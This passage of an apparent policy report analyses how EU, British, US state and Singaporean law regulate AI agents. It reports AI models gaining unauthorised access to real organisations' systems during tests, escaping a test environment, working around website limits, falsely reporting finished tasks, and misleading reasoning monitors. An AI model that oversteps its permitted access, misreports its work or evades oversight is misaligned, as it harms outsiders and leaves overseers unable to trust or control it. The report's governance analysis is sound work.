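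The code may not close this gap. Its signatories promise to manage risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. But a voluntary code can't extend the Act it supports, so a developer that breaks its promise about testing may lose the benefits of signing without risking a fine. The British general duties have no general exception for testing, although they would not cover most hacking.

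### High-risk systems and the missing standards

The Act's other main set of duties covers high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component in certain regulated products, such as machinery or medical devices, or if its intended use falls in a listed area such as hiring, education or the courts. The company that builds the system must manage its risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and achieve "appropriate" accuracy and robustness.

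Harmonised standards are supposed to turn these goals into technical detail. The process has four steps:

1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, for a standard.
2. Committees of experts, many of them from companies, draft it and national bodies vote on it.
3. The Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
4. A firm that follows the standard then enjoys a presumption that it complies with the duties the standard covers.

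The Commission asked for the AI standards in 2023, and the standards bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025. Many member states were also late in appointing the authorities that would enforce the duties. The first duties were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, arguing that companies should not have to comply before the standards and other support were available. It wanted the start date to depend on when that support became available, but the Parliament and member states preferred fixed dates.

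| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| In listed areas such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| In regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

Britain's general duties apply even where there is no code. The EU wrote duties that were almost as general, but suspended them because it did not want firms to interpret them on their own. The suspension protected firms from uncertainty, but left people affected by hiring software without the promised protection for another 16 months.

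The amendment took about seven months to pass, which is quick for EU legislation. It also added a prescriptive rule banning AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, just over a year after the Commission proposed the wider amendment. A legislature can therefore write a precise rule quickly when the harm is easy to describe and few people will defend it.

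### Why the Act fits agents poorly

EU lawmakers wrote most of the Act before agents were widely used. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act rests on three assumptions that agents undermine: that a system has clear boundaries when a firm deploys it, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company in the chain has a distinct role.

In an Anthropic experiment, Claude ran a small office shop. It found suppliers and adjusted its stock competently, but sold metal cubes below cost and told staff it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. A later version lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console when the *Wall Street Journal* tried it. Accuracy tests work well for software that reads X-rays, because each answer is right or wrong, but they are of little use for judging a shopkeeper that makes hundreds of connected decisions.

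Selling snacks is not on the Act's high-risk list either, so most of the high-risk duties would not apply to such an agent. An agent that can do almost anything is harder to classify, because its classification depends largely on its intended use. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk unless their provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its instructions and contracts. A disclaimer would not be enough if the same materials showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. This would close a loophole, but the high-risk duties will not apply until December 2027.

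Gardhouse and colleagues also make three criticisms of the institutions that apply the Act. One is that the Act relies heavily on self-regulation, because developers have wide discretion under the code and industry helps to write the standards. The code partly supports this criticism, since it lets developers set their own limits on acceptable risk. However, it also asks for outside evaluators in many cases and requires developers to show the AI Office their unredacted frameworks. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties still depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results itself.

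Enforcement is also divided among several authorities. Suppose an Italian software company builds an agent on an American model, and a French accountancy practice uses it. The agent emails one client's tax records to another client. The AI Office supervises the model, national authorities supervise the agent as a system, and the data protection authority investigates the leak. Each might reasonably suspect that the main fault lay in something another authority oversees. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, find that no company in such a chain has a complete view of it either.

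The third criticism is that governments struggle to pay for the expertise needed to oversee agents. Gao reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which national body would be their single contact point for the Act, although the deadline was August 2025. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, notes criticism of the Commission itself over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

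Only the criticism about self-regulation is specific to goals and codes. A country without a working authority could not enforce a precise rule about agents' payments either, and two authorities can disagree about who should enforce even a clearly written rule.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, while federal bills remain pending. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of that year. The laws combine management-based duties with a few fixed rules.

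| | Management-based parts | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| California | Large developers write, publish and follow a safety framework | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York | Large developers publish a safety framework | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois | Independent auditors examine large developers | An audit every year from 2028 |

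The fixed rules should be easier to enforce, because it is easy to check whether a report was filed within 72 hours, but the definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. California counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also counts some cases in which a model deceives its developer, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which generally means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A breach like the one at Hugging Face might not need reporting in California, while the EU code explicitly covers cyberattacks and allows five days to report them.

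The frameworks are more flexible, but they may reward vagueness. California can penalise a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow its own framework. It is easier to catch a developer breaking a detailed promise than a promise to take appropriate care. An audit, as in Illinois, can help show whether a developer did what it promised, but it is less useful for judging whether the promise was good enough, a gap that ARI criticised in all three laws.

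The laws also use thresholds to protect smaller companies. California's main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to The Paypers, a trade publication, New York's duties also start at $500 million in revenue. The next table shows how the rules apply to four invented firms.

| Invented firm | State laws | EU law |
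|---|---|---|
| A developer with an advanced model and revenue of $5 billion | Full duties | Systemic-risk duties |
| A start-up with an equally advanced model, 200 staff and revenue of $100 million | In California, a report on each new model and on critical incidents, but no safety framework | Systemic-risk duties, with lighter reporting for firms that sign the code |
| A software company that builds a hiring agent on another firm's model | None | High-risk duties from December 2027 |
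| An accountancy practice that uses an email agent | None | Few duties |

A revenue threshold measures what a company can afford, not how dangerous its model is. This gap rarely matters if only companies with high revenue can train the most advanced models. But a start-up can raise billions from investors before it sells anything, and might then train a model as capable as a large rival's without having to publish a framework.

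The EU bases its requirements on the model and then makes allowances for the developer's size. The code lets small firms give less detail in their reports and assign oversight of risk to one board member instead of a committee. It extends these concessions to small mid-cap enterprises, which the EU defines as firms that have outgrown the small-business category but have fewer than 750 employees and meet certain financial limits. This seems a better way to regulate developers, because a small firm with a dangerous model still has to control the risk.

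Neither approach helps the accountancy practice much. The state laws require no paperwork from it, but they also don't help it decide what its agent should be allowed to do.

### Guidance written for agents

Singapore offers that kind of help. In January 2026 its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which is written for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build them or buy them. It groups its advice under four headings:

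1. Assess the risks first, and limit what the agent can do and which tools and data it can reach.
2. Keep people accountable, with points at which a person must approve an important action.
3. Use technical controls throughout the agent's life, including tests before deployment and monitoring afterwards.
4. Tell the people who use the agent what it can do, and train them to use it responsibly.

The framework is only guidance, so a firm may ignore it, although the firm remains responsible for its agent under Singapore's other laws. The government can revise the framework without legislation, which should make it easier to keep current than any of the American laws, where changing the main definitions requires a vote. From 2027 California's technology department must review the definitions in SB 53 every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

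It is unclear whether any government has made binding rules for software agents as a class. The EU and the American states regulate them through broader categories such as models, high-risk uses and large developers. In November 2026 the EU's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, was still discussing agents as a possible subject for its future work, according to Uuk.

Two binding laws come fairly close to a goal-based code for autonomous AI. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This gives companies a reason to supervise their agents but does not specify any precautions. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which covers self-driving vehicles, also starts with a goal. It requires ministers to set safety principles that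 aim for a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. Officials can compare a self-driving car's crashes with those of human drivers, but nobody has a comparable figure for agents that handle email, purchases and computer code.

### The record in December 2026

| Regime | Type | Enforcement to date | Time to revise | Small firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary code, mostly management-based, supporting a binding goal | Information requests since August 2026; no formal proceedings over the agent incidents by 6 December | Nine months to draft; review at least every two years; too early to tell how long a revision takes | Lighter reporting and simpler oversight |
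| EU high-risk duties | Goals supported by harmonised standards | None before December 2027 | About seven months to pass the postponement; standards are late | Some simplified paperwork; too early to tell whether it helps |
| California SB 53 | Management-based, with fixed reporting deadlines | In force for 11 months; too early to tell | Yearly review of definitions from 2027; changes need legislation | No framework required at or below $500 million in revenue |
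| New York RAISE Act | Management-based, with a fixed reporting deadline | None before January 2027 | Changes to the Act need legislation; too early to tell how long they take | Main duties start above $500 million in revenue |
| Illinois SB 315 | Management-based, with yearly audits | None before 2027; audits start in 2028 | Changes to the Act need legislation; too early to tell how long they take | Audits apply only to large developers |
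| Singapore's framework for agents | Guidance | Not enforceable in itself | No legislation needed; too early to tell how often it will change | Any firm can use it; too early to tell how many small ones do |

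## Do the conditions for good codes hold for AI agents?

Existing AI laws are too new to show whether goals and codes work for agents. The record of workplace safety codes offers an indirect test, because it shows what a code needs to work. One of HSE's criteria for approving a code is that there is a method with a strong claim to be right, and fifty years of experience suggest four further conditions. Legionella control meets all five well, which is partly why HSE could compare Amey's conduct with a written code point by point.

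| Condition | Legionella in a prison | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Experts agree on a good method | Yes: engineers know which temperatures and checks control the bacteria | For limiting what an agent can reach, largely; for predicting what it will do, no |
| The duty holder knows and controls the risk | Yes: Amey managed the pipes and could test the water | Several firms each know and control a part |
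| The hazard stays similar between revisions | Yes: the bacteria thrive in the same conditions as in 1991 | No: behaviour changes with each model and sometimes during use |
| Incidents come to light | Usually: doctors can diagnose the disease, and water samples can point to the source | Often not: victims may notice nothing |
| Inspectors can judge other methods | Yes: they can check whether the water is safe | For simple safeguards only |

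Few workplace hazards meet the conditions for a good code as well as legionella does. Employers fail to report many injuries, and the guidance on cladding before the Grenfell fire was wrong. A code can still help if a condition is only partly met, but it will cover less of the risk.

### Who knows what about an agent

Reed and colleagues, a professor and five student researchers at Queen Mary University of London, studied how well British and EU law on online content, personal data, financial services and AI works for autonomous systems. They found that these laws rest on three assumptions, namely that a firm can assess and control the risks of its own activities, that people make the decisions, and that the firm can explain afterwards what went wrong. Microsoft funded the research, although some of the researchers' proposals would give suppliers like Microsoft more duties.

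The first assumption fails because knowledge about an agent is split across its supply chain. Suppose an accountancy practice buys an agent to answer its email. The developer of the underlying model knows where the model tends to fail but not how the practice will use it. The software company that turned the model into an agent knows what accountants want but may not understand the model's safeguards. The practice knows its clients but may know nothing about the weaknesses the other two firms have found. Suppliers may keep a risk confidential or fail to notice it, and some risks appear only when the parts work together.

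The law often holds the practice responsible anyway. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection regulator rejected this defence. A broad duty can therefore cover harm that software caused without a human decision. Reed and colleagues object that such a duty may punish a firm for a risk the firm could neither understand nor control.

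EU law already requires suppliers to share some of what they know. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a guide for firms that build agents, explains that the developer of a general-purpose model must supply technical documentation. The firm that builds an agent on the model must obtain this documentation and use it when assessing risks, but must also look for risks that the documentation leaves out. Reed and colleagues consider such documents too generic, because a developer cannot predict how the risks will differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London.

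Users of *COSHH Essentials* also depend on their suppliers' documents, but chemical data sheets use standard hazard phrases. AI documentation does not yet have an equally simple system.

Nannini and colleagues also identify a gap that Reed and colleagues do not discuss. Some agents find new tools while they work, such as an online database or a booking service. EU law requires a written agreement between the builder of a high-risk system and its suppliers, but the builder cannot sign one with a supplier the agent has not yet found.

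The prospects for control are better than for knowledge. An agent that summarises email needs permission to read messages, not to send or delete them. If its connection to the mailbox offers no way to delete messages, the agent can't delete any through it, whatever its instructions or reasoning. A factory owner can likewise fit a guard to a press without knowing why a worker might reach into it. But an agent that needs to send email can still send the wrong message, and Nannini and colleagues warn more generally that agents can do harm with permissions they legitimately hold.

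### How far experts agree on a method

Limiting an agent's permissions is probably the closest thing to an agreed good method. Nannini and colleagues report that academic security researchers and the industry group OWASP both recommend enforcing limits outside the model, because a written instruction such as "do not delete files" may fail. An approved code could already recommend this.

There is much less agreement on how to tell whether an agent will behave well. Nannini and colleagues cite a survey that sorts the security threats from agents into five categories, and judge that the draft European standards deal substantively with only two. The drafts don't properly cover agents that delegate to other agents, accumulate memories over many sessions, or find new tools. A European group writing standards for web browsers decided to leave out browsers with built-in agents, because there was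 too little experience with them and the technology was still unstable. HSE would probably have refused to approve a code for the same reasons.

Developers also describe their methods as unfinished. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing frontier training that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally, these would be safety cases, which are comprehensive, evidence-based arguments like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and expects its guidelines to change. A regulator could require such a document now but could not yet write a code explaining what a convincing one contains.

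### Behaviour that changes during use

Reed and colleagues worry about "runtime behavioural drift", a term they take from Nannini and colleagues for an agent whose behaviour shifts as it interacts with the world. Nannini and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change, which have different consequences under EU law:

1. An agent may choose among tools that its builder listed, or use information from the current session. If the builder foresaw, tested and documented this, the agent needs no new assessment.
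2. An agent may continue to learn after release, so that its underlying model changes. It may need a new assessment if the first one did not cover this.
3. An agent may find unforeseen uses for its tools, build up memories that alter its behaviour, or develop ways around human oversight. Its builder may be unable to tell whether it still behaves as it did in the original assessment.

A code could deal with much of the first two by telling firms to list an agent's tools and to retest an agent that learns. The third is harder because nobody can test everything in advance. An agent that has ten tools and takes six steps can use them in up to a million different sequences. Nannini and colleagues recommend regularly recording the agent's tools, memory and rules, and reassessing the agent when monitoring shows that its behaviour has moved too far from the original tests. They conclude that a high-risk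 agent whose behaviour drifts in ways that can't be traced cannot meet the AI Act's requirements.

A firm can avoid some drift by choosing an agent that keeps no memory between sessions and cannot add tools, but it has less control over the arrival of new models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a simulated security test in which the only solution lay outside the permitted area. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about applying the results outside a simulation. Still, a code describing Mythos 5's typical behaviour could have been out of date by the next release, while advice to isolate the test would have suited all three models.

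### Incidents that nobody notices

The victims of an AI agent may not know they have been harmed, whereas an injured worker usually knows about the injury even if the employer never reports it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into three organisations' systems during tests, and that the two organisations Anthropic first managed to reach had not noticed. Anthropic had not noticed either. The earliest incident dated from April, but Anthropic began searching its records in July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

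The search was also harder than checking a factory's accident book. Anthropic first examined about 141,000 test records but missed some others, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. Only Anthropic, as the developer, had the records, so no one else could have done the search.

Reed and colleagues argue that the law can discourage firms from monitoring their agents, because close monitoring creates evidence that a firm knew about a problem, while a firm that monitors little can plausibly claim ignorance. One discovery can also expose a firm to action by several regulators. If a bank's monitoring reveals that its agent treats some customers unfairly, the bank may have broken financial, data protection and AI law at once. They conclude that firms will prefer ignorance when the knowledge would come too late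 to prevent harm but early enough to establish responsibility.

Anthropic's conduct doesn't fit this prediction neatly. It found the first three incidents within two days of starting its search and published them less than a week later. But it looked only after a competitor's disclosure, and the AI Office could not yet fine developers. Firms may be less open once they expect their reports to lead to penalties.

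A law can reduce the incentive to stay ignorant by rewarding firms that report themselves. Britain's data protection regulator says it takes such reports into account. A law can also make records compulsory, as the AI Act does for high-risk systems. These records must show what actually changed, not only what the agent claims to have done. Nannini and colleagues cite a study in which agents reported finishing tasks when the computer systems showed otherwise.

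### Judging an agent's performance

A workplace inspector can check whether an unfamiliar machine guard keeps hands out of the machine. Reed and colleagues ask what the equivalent check would be for an agent's decision. Judges can usually imagine what a careful person would have done, but they can't put themselves in an AI system's position. Because there are no agreed measurements, Reed and colleagues propose requiring an agent to perform at least as well as a human in the same situation. Human accountants could then give evidence about an accounting agent, much as doctors give evidence about other doctors.

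This works for a single decision but can miss a danger that Reed and colleagues themselves describe. If 1,000 firms use agents built on the same model, one weakness can produce the same mistake in all of them on the same day. Each agent might make fewer mistakes than a human over a year and still contribute to a failure that 1,000 separate employees would be very unlikely to cause. An inspector who judges one firm at a time would not see that the failure was shared.

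Reed and colleagues find that guidance softens, in practice, even laws that require a result, where the regulator need only ask whether the firm achieved it. Once a regulator has published advice, its enforcement policy may state or imply that a firm that followed the advice need only correct the problem for the future. Regulators also find it hard to justify severe penalties for isolated failures, since even good management only reduces risk. The resulting standard is stricter than reasonable care but well short of absolute.

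British workplace law is more open about this, because it limits the duty from the start to what is "reasonably practicable". Softening a duty is fair if the guidance describes a method that works, but for agents it could excuse firms that followed untested advice. There is little advice to follow yet. Reed and colleagues report that the British regulators they studied were still consulting or doing research on autonomous AI. Spain's data protection authority has moved faster, publishing 71 pages of guidance on agents in February 2026, according to Nannini and colleagues.

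The two papers also differ on who will check high-risk systems in the EU. Reed and colleagues describe testing by a national authority as the alternative to following a European standard. Nannini and colleagues explain that providers will do their own assessments of most systems in listed areas such as hiring, and that only some biometric systems will need an outside assessment. On their account, inspectors will usually see the provider's evidence first, and perhaps only after something has gone wrong.

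### What Reed and colleagues propose

Reed and colleagues want regulation to reach the suppliers, either through contracts or directly. British financial rules already require firms that outsource important work to have their suppliers promise to disclose developments that could seriously affect the service, cooperate with the regulator and give access to relevant data and premises. As a result, many suppliers now offer special terms for financial firms. AI suppliers will probably resist making similar promises about agents because they can't predict what the agents will do, and a small accountancy practice could hardly insist on them.

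Britain's rules for critical third parties in finance also offer a model for regulating developers directly. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. A designated supplier must assess itself every year, test how it would cope with emergencies and undergo an annual review. But foreign governments may object if Britain regulates their companies, and a developer could face contradictory rules in many countries. Regulators may also lack the expertise to interpret what suppliers tell them. Reed and colleagues suggest that the developers' own staff might have to do the analysis, which would raise the old complaint again that firms judge themselves.

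Their last proposal is to watch agents while they work instead of reviewing decisions afterwards. This would require automated supervision, probably by other AI systems, which can be misled. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the systems the model attacked as simulated. Monitors that could block an action as it happened reliably caught the behaviour.

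Reed and colleagues still think outcomes, guidelines and duties to manage risk are appropriate tools. But they expect regulators to rely more on precautions that each firm designs for itself, and they doubt that checklists for retrospective audits will work. This supports a general duty for agents more than a detailed industry-wide code.

### The tests that reached real systems

The 2026 incidents show how these conditions apply to a real failure. Anthropic describes four, all during cybersecurity tests that the same outside company had built. In each test, a Claude model had to find hidden information in a fictional computer network. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems while trying to complete the exercise.

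At first Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because the models had described the internet as part of the simulation in their reasoning. In September it changed its view, and it now believes that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and were reckless in pursuing the task. One model did stop after concluding that its target was real, but when Anthropic reran the test from earlier points, it usually continued. A single good outcome was therefore weak evidence of how the model would behave next time, as Reed and colleagues would expect. Anthropic had not learned from its tests before release that the problem was this serious.

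No existing law clearly covered the tests. If a country had applied British-style duties to AI development, including research, it could have used a general duty alone, a general duty with an approved code, or a fixed ban on internet access. The code in the next table includes practices from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month after the first disclosure.

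| Invented law | What it would have required before the test | What the regulator would have to prove afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| General duty to protect outsiders, so far as is reasonably practicable | Work out how the test could affect outsiders and take every precaution that is not grossly disproportionate | The test exposed outsiders to a risk; the developer must then prove that it could not reasonably have done more |
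| The same duty with an approved code | Isolate the test by default, check the isolation before each run, tell the model which systems it may touch and monitor it live, or meet the duty another way | The developer left out a relevant step; the court then presumes the matter that the step concerns unless the developer shows that it complied another way |
| Ban on live internet access in cybersecurity tests | Keep the connection closed | The connection was open |

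Under the general duty, the regulator would have had a strong case. Anthropic has acknowledged that checking the connections beforehand and monitoring the tests live would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. Checking a connection is a small burden compared with the harm of breaking into a stranger's database, so a court would probably consider it reasonably practicable. But Anthropic faced no such prosecution when it wrote its candid account. A firm facing prosecution might have disclosed much less, and the regulator would then have needed its own experts and access to the records.

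An approved code would have made the missing check easier to use in court and, more importantly, might have reminded somebody to do it. A regulator could have written a code covering isolation and checks before the incidents, because isolation was already normal practice. Most of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests were not supposed to have internet access. Some of the other advice came from the incidents themselves. Anthropic now tells its partners to make sure that each exercise has a solution, because a model that can't complete its task may look elsewhere.

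The ban would have been the easiest to enforce, since a network log could prove a breach without any argument about what was reasonable. But Anthropic and its partner thought they were already doing what it required, so it would have prevented the incidents only if the threat of a penalty had led one of them to check. A better prescriptive rule would have required them to test the connection before every run and record the result, which an inspector could verify as easily as a monthly water temperature reading.

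A rule against internet access during tests would have affected two related incidents differently. OpenAI had isolated its test environment, but its models escaped through a flaw that nobody knew about. If the rule had required only a closed connection, OpenAI might have complied and still caused the harm, whereas a general duty would also have covered its monitoring and the strength of the barrier. In the other incident, Anthropic reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in a test the institute was running. A ban on such access would have prevented that incident by forbidding the test in that form.

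### The companies' own restrictions

Both companies later chose fixed restrictions. In August, Anthropic asked its testing partners to keep cybersecurity tests off the internet by default, but allowed exceptions where somebody could reliably detect and stop a model that went beyond its task. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that by October the company had gone further with its own tests, cutting live web access for internal evaluations after finding that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions.

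OpenAI did something similar. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. In October, OpenAI said it would no longer let frontier models reach the internet during training, according to *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026).

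This gives some support to the case for prescriptive rules. The two companies know more about their models than any regulator does, and after several failures both preferred a simple prohibition to case-by-case judgement, at least for some of their work. That weakens the argument that the technology changes too quickly for any fixed rule. A simple prohibition can make sense because nobody can predict what the next model will do.

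The restrictions do not show that a legal ban would work as well. A company can lift its own restriction in an afternoon if it proves harmful, while a legislature might need a year. A few months without another disclosed incident would also prove little, because the earlier ones went unnoticed for so long. The restrictions cover training and internal tests, not the agents that customers use, many of which would be useless without the internet.

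Defenders of goals add that fixed rules can become outdated as developers advance. In August, OpenAI admitted that its safety rulebook was out of date, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A strict ban could also make tests less informative. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, so it was unclear what they would do on the real internet. If every test is an obvious simulation, developers may not find out how a model behaves on the real internet until after release.

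A regulator could allow licensed exceptions for tests with live monitoring. It would then need an official who can judge whether the monitoring is good enough, which is the same skill a general duty requires.

Relying on developers to define their own duties also has a weakness. OpenAI's published framework for complying with California's law and the EU's AI Act applies its risk process to released models, but to internal models only in some cases, and the 2026 incidents happened in tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes controls for research, staff use and public release, but describing controls does not legally oblige a company to keep them.

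### Close supervision of a few developers

Regulators could avoid some of these problems by supervising the leading developers continuously. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, published by the research organisation GovAI, argues for this. Supervisors are officials with powers to gather information and wide discretion over how to use it. The article argues that supervision is justified only if no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could work. It concludes that supervising developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta meets these conditions.

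The proposal is more realistic for AI than for factories because there are so few developers. HSE can't station an inspector in every workshop, but a government could assign a team to each AI company. The team could ask to see how a security test worked before it ran and require a change the same day, without waiting for a new code. It could also compare companies. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, a supervisor could have told every developer to search its records. Without a supervisor, Anthropic decided on its own to search its records.

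Supervisors would need much better access than most regulators have now. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examine its test records and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. Developers can therefore give outside experts this kind of access, but a supervisor would need a right to it, which the company could not withdraw.

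Sceptics will point out that the same few officials would deal with the same few companies for years and might come to share their outlook. Tombs and Whyte's account of British enforcement also shows the risk of a government that wants less regulation controlling the regulator's budget. A few fixed rules would limit the damage, because outsiders could still see whether a company had reported an incident on time or kept the required records, even if supervisors had stopped asking difficult questions.

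### Small deployers

None of this would suit an accountancy practice with six employees. No government can supervise every such firm closely, and the firm cannot investigate a model. But the firm does control what the agent may read, send and spend, and advice on those permissions should last longer than advice about any particular model. A short code is therefore more promising for small deployers than for developers.

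The Spanish guidance contains a rule of thumb that could form part of one. As Nannini and colleagues explain, an agent should not do all three of the following without human oversight:

- process information from untrusted sources
- have access to sensitive data
- take actions that affect people

The practice's email agent does all three, because it reads messages from strangers, can open clients' tax records and sends replies. The practice could take away its access to the tax records, or let it only write drafts, which a person must send. The owner doesn't need to understand the model to do either, and an inspector could check the settings in a few minutes.

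But approval takes time. If the agent drafts 200 replies a day and someone spends 30 seconds on each, checking takes an hour and forty minutes. The person may soon approve everything without reading it, a danger that Reed and colleagues also note. Nannini and colleagues would vary the level of checking with the risk of each action, so that a routine appointment reminder goes out automatically while a message with a tax return attached waits for a person to approve it. This saves time but requires software that can distinguish the two, which a small firm can't build itself.

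The owner will also struggle to choose a safe product. Nannini and colleagues cite a 2025 index of 30 agents in use, in which fewer than 20% of developers disclosed formal safety policies and fewer than 10% reported an outside safety evaluation. A code for small deployers would therefore depend on their suppliers also having a duty to sell agents with limited permissions by default and to explain in plain words what changes when the owner extends those permissions.
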